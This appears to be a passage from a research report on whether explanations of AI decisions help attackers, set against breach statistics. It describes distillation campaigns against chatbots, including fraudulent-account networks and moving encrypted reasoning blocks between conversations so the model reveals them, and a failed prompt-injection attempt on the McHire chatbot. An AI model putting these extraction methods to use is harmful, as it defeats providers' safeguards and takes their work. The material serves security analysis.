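The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Access was mostly either full or nonexistent, and the researchers describe the assumptions in the attack papers as too favorable to the attacker.

The second row is the most relevant to explanations. A limit of 100 queries would stop an attack that needs 1,000, but in the laboratory tests, gradients cut some attacks of that size to ten queries. An explanation could therefore make copying possible for this group, whereas attackers with unlimited queries would save only time and money. The survey doesn't show how often this happens, because the kinds of access that Grosse and colleagues combined did not include explanations. It also provides little evidence about lenders, since only 4.8% of participants worked in finance and insurance.

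A limit of 100 queries also assumes that each attacker has one account.

### Copying chatbots through the front door

The best evidence that real attackers consider models worth attacking comes from companies that sell access to chatbots. They report large campaigns of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when rivals distil those models without permission.

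Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) reported that private companies and researchers around the world had frequently tried to copy Google's models. In one campaign, attackers sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts to try to make it print the full reasoning it writes before answering, which it normally shows users only in summary. The range of questions suggested to Google that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the attack as it happened and protected the reasoning.

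Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic broke the total down as follows:

| Company accused | Exchanges | Did it seek reasoning text? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Yes, by asking Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers |
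| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Yes, in a later phase |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Anthropic mentions only coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. Only a very strict limit on each account could have stopped this, and banning an account achieved little because a new one replaced it.

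OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (30 September 2026) describes a campaign aimed at hidden reasoning and dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, or about four each. The Russian magazine Хакер reports in *В OpenAI заявляют, что прервали кампанию по дистилляции, связанную с Moonshot AI* (2026) that OpenAI later found similar activity from 15,000 users' accounts. OpenAI linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged together, and it said that the requests had not necessarily succeeded.

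OpenAI encrypts a model's reasoning and gives it to the customer's software as a block of unreadable data. The software sends the block back with each new request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it. The attackers took a block from one conversation, put it into another, and asked the model there to turn it back into text. They went around the encryption, much as Schneier observed of cryptography generally. OpenAI stresses that nobody broke the encryption or got into a database.

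Independent researchers had found a similar weakness. In early July, they gave encrypted reasoning from the strongest models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. After the companies acknowledged the report, the researchers could no longer repeat the attack.

These campaigns don't fit the argument that attackers get in anyway through stolen passwords and unpatched software, because nobody had to steal an employee's password. Google's analysts write that anyone who wanted a company's technical secrets once had to break into its network, but that ordinary access is now enough to clone some of a model's abilities. The attackers still had to get past some ordinary security, since they needed fake accounts, and Anthropic responded partly by checking new sign-ups more carefully.

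### What hidden reasoning adds

A chatbot's reasoning text, which the model writes on the way to an answer, is a looser kind of explanation than a feature attribution, and it may not give the real reason for the answer. This matters to a customer who wants to check a decision and to anyone who wants to evade one. It matters much less to someone copying the model, because a second model can learn from reasoning that leads to correct answers even if that reasoning doesn't describe what happened inside the first.

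OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* gives two main reasons for protecting this text. First, reasoning can contain information that the final answer leaves out, which makes it especially valuable for training. For example, the answer to a mathematics problem may be one number, while the working shows how to reach it. Second, a copied model can acquire skills in hacking or biology without the safeguards that limit how people use the original. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* quotes Anthropic as calling transcripts of reasoning the most valuable kind of data for copiers.

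The attackers' behaviour supports the claim that reasoning is valuable, since moving encrypted blocks between conversations is more trouble than collecting answers. But a model can also be copied from its answers alone. MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, and Anthropic doesn't accuse it of seeking reasoning text. OpenAI allows for this in an internal study, which uses a second model trained on final answers, summaries of reasoning and tool use as its baseline. The study tests how much more hacking ability the second model gains if it is also trained on the exact reasoning. Every training run starts from the same model. This is close to the comparison that Oksuz and colleagues recommend for measuring marginal leakage.

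DeepSeek allegedly had Claude imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer, which is similar to running SHAP on a service that never offered explanations. The imagined reasoning may differ from the original, but getting it required only Claude's ordinary output.

The companies report that better protection has worked. In OpenAI's internal tests, automated attackers recovered hidden reasoning 54.0% of the time from GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% from GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* claimed that new methods had cut the data that copiers harvested by around 90% to 99%. This is based on copiers extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens (pieces of text a model reads and writes), according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Copiers may still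 be able to collect answers, so their copies aren't necessarily 10 to 100 times worse.

Protection also has drawbacks. Anthropic says it has turned away significant revenue, and that its filter wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, or fewer than 1,000 in every million.

All these companies stand to gain from their accusations because they compete with the firms they accuse. Anthropic also used its February post to argue for limits on exports of advanced chips to China. It based its attributions on network addresses, account details and information from partners, which outsiders can't easily check. It didn't report how much the rival models improved. None of the three accused companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the accusations. In July, Moonshot denied that its model Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. The independent researchers' work confirms that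 attackers could extract hidden reasoning, but not who did so or how much they gained.

### What a short list of attacks can prove

By 2026, there was far more evidence of copying than Apruzzese and colleagues had when they searched in 2022, before companies were selling chatbots with hidden reasoning. The evidence on evasion had changed much less. In May 2026, elShehaby and Matrawy still cited Apruzzese and colleagues in saying that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to get past an intrusion detector. They consider blind changes to network traffic the most practical attack because these require no queries or knowledge of the model.

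A lack of recorded attacks is more reassuring if attacks are usually recorded. If each attack has a probability q of being publicly recorded, the probability that n attacks leave no record is (1 − q)^n. If q were 50%, five attacks would leave no record only 3% of the time. But if q were 1%, a hundred attacks would leave no record 37% of the time, and it would take about 300 to bring that down to 5%.

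For evasion, q is probably low. A fraudulent loan that the model approved may look like any other unpaid loan. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025), in *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, studied messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. They knew about these messages only because recipients had recognised and reported them. Grosse and colleagues mention an earlier survey in which practitioners described real cases of evasion and poisoning, so finding no incidents in a database does not mean that none happened.

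The chatbot companies noticed copying partly because it took thousands or millions of similar requests. Copiers who need fewer requests because they use explanations are therefore more likely to be missing from the record.

Attackers have also had few explanations to misuse. None of the security products in the earlier cases explained individual decisions to outsiders, so the lack of attacks using such explanations is weak evidence of what would happen if they did. Chatbots are the closest test. Once their makers had reasoning text worth hiding, people trying to copy the models sought as much of it as the interface allowed, then looked for ways around the interface's limits.

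Attackers may also be using simple methods only because those methods still work. In response to the claim that real attackers don't compute gradients, Nasr and colleagues, who fooled Gmail's file classifier, describe an attacker who doesn't need them. He changes parts of a file at random, tests the results, keeps the best one and repeats. Their experiments suggest that gradients are good at finding the parts worth changing, so an explanation that revealed those parts would save him many random tries. A phisher who can get by with a blurred logo doesn't need that help, but he might want it if detectors learned to recognize blurred logos.

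## Breach records: passwords, network flaws and AI systems

A phisher who gets a page with a blurred logo past a detector usually wants a password, which may let him into a company's network. Burt's critics argue that explanations add little because criminals already have so many ways to break in. Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly counts of how the break-ins began, which we can use to check part of that argument.

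### How break-ins begin

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries between November 2024 and October 2025. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) covers attacks that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated during 2025. Both record how the attacker first got in:

| First step | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
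| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Phishing by email or other message | 16% | 6% (email only) |
| Deception by a live person, often by phone | 6% | 11% (phone only) |
| Using stolen credentials, such as passwords | 13% | 9% |
| Taking over another attacker's break-in | Not listed | 10% |

Software flaws and stolen credentials together account for about 44% of the breaches in Verizon's count and 41% in Mandiant's. Adding breaches that began with tricking staff raises the shares to about 66% and 58%. Most intruders therefore get in by one of these three methods, none of which requires an explanation of an AI model's decision.

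Some flaws have no patch when attackers first use them, so the critics' phrase "unpatched software" is only partly right. The flaws that Mandiant saw exploited most often in 2025, in SAP, Oracle and Microsoft server software, were all first exploited before a patch existed. At least four groups had probably exploited the SAP flaw before the company released a patch in April. Six more used it afterwards, and faster patching could have stopped only the later attacks.

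Many organisations patch slowly. Verizon studied flaws that the United States government lists as known to be used by attackers. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43. The median organisation also had more of these flaws to fix, up from 11 to 16. According to CPO Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploitation Leaps Ahead of Stolen Credentials as #1 Initial Breach Cause* (2026), Verizon's researchers blame slow patching more than AI for the rise in exploited flaws.

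Verizon's 13% figure also understates the role of passwords because it covers only the first step of a breach. An intruder may exploit a flaw in one server, find an administrator's password there, and use it to reach another. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches.

The financial sector's own figures, in Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026), are more useful to a lender. Of 1,300 breaches at financial and insurance companies, 22% began with an exploited flaw, 20% with phishing and 15% with stolen credentials. A lender that patched every flaw would still be exposed to phishing, which started almost as many breaches as exploited flaws did.

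### Why the counts differ

Verizon combines its own investigations and public reports with the records of almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, police forces and insurers. It also collects cases in bulk from large extortion campaigns, so a single campaign that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies can raise the share of breaches that begin with a flaw.

Mandiant counts only its own investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025, and its clients are not a random sample of victims. Financial companies made up 14.6% of its investigations but about 6% of the breaches Verizon counted, so the two firms' totals could differ even if they classified every case the same way.

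They also classify cases differently. Mandiant uses the category "prior compromise" when attackers enter through a foothold that another group has already established. If one group gets in with a phishing email and a second group takes over to demand a ransom, Mandiant can record the second group's first step as a prior compromise, while an investigator who traced the whole chain might call it phishing. This may explain part of the gap between Verizon's 16% and Mandiant's 6%, especially now that groups work together closely. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) puts the median time between the first group's break-in and the handover at 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

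Changes in how breaches are categorized can also look like changes in crime. Verizon's share for credentials fell from 22% to 13% in a year, but it would have been 16% if Verizon had not started listing live deception separately that year. Verizon's shares also exclude breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse, whereas Mandiant's include insiders, who account for 6% of its cases. Excluding them would raise Mandiant's share for exploited flaws from 32% to about 34%.

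Mandiant's percentages cover only the investigations in which it could identify the intruder's first step. Intruders who used a hidden program called BRICKSTORM stayed inside networks for an average of 393 days. Companies commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the evidence of how these intruders got in was often gone by the time anyone noticed them. The percentages therefore probably underrepresent patient, skilled intruders, who are also the most likely to study a target closely.

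A third sample, IBM's yearly study of breaches, has a different top attack method. eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) reports that phishing came first. The lender shouldn't give much weight to which method tops a particular list.

### Breaches of AI models and applications

IBM sponsored and analysed a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, of 602 organisations that had suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. More than 20% of them reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications, according to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026). The figure in IBM's *13% Of Organizations Reported Breaches Of AI Models Or Applications* (2025) was 13%.

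Of the organisations with an AI-related breach, 92% lacked proper access controls for AI, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The year before, it was 97%. The 92% figure may be right, but IBM sells security products and services, advertises them in the same article, and benefits if readers conclude that they need better controls.

The 20% does not mean that one company in five has had its AI breached, because every organisation in the sample had already suffered a breach of some kind. The 92% is also hard to interpret without knowing how many of the other organisations lacked controls. IBM reports that only 40% of organisations used access controls on AI models and data, so about 60% did not. If both figures measure the same thing and a fifth of the sample had an AI-related breach, the share x of the remaining organisations that lacked controls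 satisfies

0.2 × 92 + 0.8x = 60

which gives x = 52%. Missing controls were thus more common among organisations with an AI-related breach, but perhaps not as overwhelmingly as 92% suggests. Nor does the gap prove that the missing controls caused the breaches, since an organisation that neglects access to its AI may neglect much else.

The most common causes were outside the models. Compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (the interfaces programs use to exchange data) accounted for 27%, and mistakes in setting up cloud services for another 27%. This fits Schneier's view that a computer storing a model is usually easier to attack than the model itself.

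IBM also found similar rates of incidents whether organisations used open-source AI or an outside vendor's. Anyone can usually download an open-source model's parameters, so if keeping parameters secret helped prevent breaches, we might expect open-source users to have had more incidents. But the similar rates are weak evidence about the value of secrecy, because so many attackers come in through a plug-in or a badly configured server and don't need the parameters.

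One IBM figure does cover attacks on the models themselves. Model inversion (reconstructing private records) was the most expensive type of AI-related incident, averaging $6.07 million, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. A few very large losses could produce that average, so it doesn't show that inversion is common. Victims may also struggle to tell whether private records leaked through a model's answers or from a stolen database. Still, if losses of this size are typical, even a small increase in the chance of inversion would matter. An explanation that raised the yearly chance from 0.10% to 0.12% would cost the organisation about $1,200 a year on average.

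### McHire: the password and the second flaw

Most McDonald's franchisees recruit staff through McHire, a website where applicants talk to a chatbot called Olivia. Paradox.ai, the company that makes Olivia, runs the system. In June 2025, the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it, after reading complaints that the chatbot gave nonsensical answers. They describe what they did in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

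They first applied for a job and tried to manipulate the AI chatbot, Olivia, with prompt injection, which means typing instructions meant to override a chatbot's own. It didn't work, apparently because Olivia could give only preset replies.

They then found a login page for restaurant owners with a small link for Paradox.ai's own staff. They entered 123456 as both the username and the password and got administrator access to a test restaurant. This access alone gave them little, since all the restaurant's employees worked for Paradox.ai.

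The second flaw turned a minor mistake into a serious one. The researchers applied for a job at the test restaurant and watched how the site fetched their application. The request contained an identification number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number and sent the request again, the site returned a different applicant's details. The site had not checked whether the account was allowed to see that record, so a real restaurant manager with a strong password could have done the same. Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

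Carroll and Curry say they and anyone else with a McHire account could have retrieved the personal data of more than 64 million applicants, including names, addresses and phone numbers. The records also contained tokens for logging in to the site as the applicant. In its *Responsible Security Update* (2025), Paradox.ai agrees that the researchers briefly had access to the system containing all the chats but says most of the records were not linked to a candidate and held no personal information.

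The researchers' estimate of 64 million closely matches the ID number of their test application, so they may have assumed that every lower number belonged to a real applicant. Paradox.ai could check its own records, but it also had a reason to prefer a smaller number. Even if only one record in ten contained personal data, the flaw would have exposed more than six million people.

Paradox.ai says the researchers downloaded only seven chats, five of which contained candidates' personal information, and that nobody else had used the test account. McDonald's also said five records were viewed, according to Communications of the ACM. Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the researchers' report. Before the researchers did, nobody had logged in to the account since 2019, and the company's own security tests had missed the second flaw.

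An explanation of Olivia's decisions would not have helped anyone reach these records. It might have helped an applicant who wanted a better result, but perhaps not by much, because the researchers found it easy to guess which answers an employer would like. McHire's personality test asked, for example, whether the phrase "enjoys overtime" described the applicant. Fixing the trivial password that left the system open to intruders did not make these answers harder to guess.

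Paradox.ai called the incident isolated, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam complicated that account. According to Fast Feed's summary of the report, *Poor Passwords Tattle on AI Hiring Bot Maker Paradox.ai*, malware on a developer's computer had stolen usernames and passwords for various services. The developer had used one seven-digit password for accounts belonging to several of Paradox.ai's large corporate clients.

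Seven digits allow ten million combinations, which a computer making a thousand guesses a second could try in less than three hours. No guessing was needed, because malware stole the password. Because the developer had reused it, one theft could have exposed several clients. The AI company's weak point was an employee's computer, so keeping the chatbot's workings secret would have made no difference.

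### Breaking in to learn how a system works

METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the July intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, seemed mainly aimed at learning how a scoring system worked. A network attack can therefore be a way to learn how a system works when its owner keeps that hidden.

Verizon's chronology of 2025 includes a similar case from ordinary software. A state-backed group gained long-term access to the development systems of F5, a maker of networking products. The group took source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet disclosed, both of which could help it attack F5's customers.

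These cases complicate the comparison between explanations and break-ins, because an attacker may break in to get the same knowledge that an explanation would provide. A lender that withholds explanations can still lose its scoring rule if someone breaks into the server that stores it. But a detailed refusal letter can spare a fraudster the trouble and risk of breaking in to learn how debt affects the score.

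### AI and the price of an attack

In its 2026 study, IBM classed one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, mostly because attackers used faked voices or video or AI-assisted malware. That share was 56% higher than the year before, which implies an earlier share of about 16%. IBM contrasts attacks that criminals can launch for thousands of dollars with breaches that cost their victims millions.

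Mandiant is more cautious. It says attackers increasingly use language models to write personal, convincing messages and to develop malware, but it does not consider 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI. The two firms may disagree less than they appear to, because an attack can be AI-enabled without AI being the reason it succeeded, as when a criminal uses AI to improve a phone call that would probably have worked anyway.

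Judging by Verizon's figures, AI seems mostly to have made familiar work easier for attackers. The median attacker in its data researched or used AI assistance for 15 different techniques, and some did so for 40 or 50. When attackers used AI to write malware or other tools, the median technique already had 55 known examples of malware that did the same job. Fewer than 2.5% of cases involved a technique with at most one known example. This still matters because an attacker who once had to buy a tool or learn to write one can now ask an AI for it. Verizon also mentions VoidLink, a set of malicious tools that an AI agent wrote in six days.

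Slow patching becomes more dangerous when attack tools are easier to build. Verizon found that the chance of attackers returning to a flaw roughly halves once they have left it alone for 30 days. One likely reason is that they can write and maintain only so many exploits at once. Verizon warns that AI could remove this limit, and attackers could then keep exploiting many more old flaws while organisations take a median of 43 days to fix each one.

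Verizon's cases end in October 2025, Mandiant's in December 2025 and IBM's in February 2026, so they predate most of this year's improvements in AI.

AI probably makes attacking models less work too, though none of the three counts measures this. Forging a payslip, opening a fake account and writing a plausible application all take labour that AI can reduce. Elze's argument about using language models to take defensive software apart supports this. An applicant who doesn't understand a list of feature attributions could ask a chatbot which figure to change.

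AI can't ease every limit on probing a model, however. If the lender accepts one application every six months, a faster computer doesn't shorten the wait or lower any fee for each application. As labour gets cheaper, limits like these account for a larger share of the time and money needed to probe a model, so an explanation that saves queries remains useful to an attacker.

An attacker's choice depends on which price falls faster. If AI cut the price of the stolen password in the earlier least-cost example from $500 to $100, the attacker would switch to querying only if explanations brought its cost below $100. An applicant who wants a loan wouldn't benefit from a cheaper password, but might find fraud worthwhile if forgery became cheaper.

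More spending by defenders could have the opposite effect. IBM reports that in a follow-up survey in May 2026, 85% of organisations said they planned to spend more on security after learning what advanced AI models could do in cyberattacks. If they spend the money well, breaking in will become harder and querying a model will be easier by comparison.

### What breach counts leave out

Ransomware appeared in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's report. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk specialist who wrote an appendix to the report, warns against the common mistake of concluding that an organisation has a 48% chance of suffering a ransomware attack. A case entered the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed it, it met Verizon's criteria, and a contributor had access to it.

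Verizon defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data to an unauthorised party, so a loan obtained by deception doesn't count as one, even if the lender notices the deception. The applicant who moves debt into her husband's name receives money, but the only data that leaves the lender is her own approval letter.

Copying a model through its public interface is a less clear case. The model's owner might reasonably call it a breach of confidentiality, because the copier ends up with something close to the model. But the copier received each answer as a customer who had asked for it, and didn't take the parameters. Mandiant mentions such copying in its foreword as a threat to intellectual property. Its table of first steps has no category for it, because the table describes how attackers get into an organisation's systems and a copier can stay outside them.

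The counts may also include attacks on models that were recorded in other categories. If someone used Proofpoint's leaked spam scores to write an email that got past the filter, and an employee then gave away a password, investigators would probably record the breach as phishing. They would have little reason to ask whether the sender had studied the filter. The 16% in Verizon's table could therefore include cases in which knowledge of a model helped, but we can't tell how many.

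People are also less likely to discover these attacks. In Mandiant's investigations, organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, heard from an outside party in 34%, and heard from the attackers in 14%, often because the attackers wanted a ransom. A successful loan fraudster has no reason to contact the lender, and an outside party is unlikely to notice anything wrong with the application.

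Percentages of breaches don't show how much the breach records leave out. Suppose a lender suffers ten break-ins over several years, four of which begin with stolen passwords or software flaws, and 50 applicants game its scoring rule in the same period. The records would show 40% for passwords and flaws whether 50 applicants had gamed the rule, 500 had, or none had. To estimate how many applicants gamed the rule, the lender would have to examine its unpaid loans and compare what those applicants claimed with what was true.
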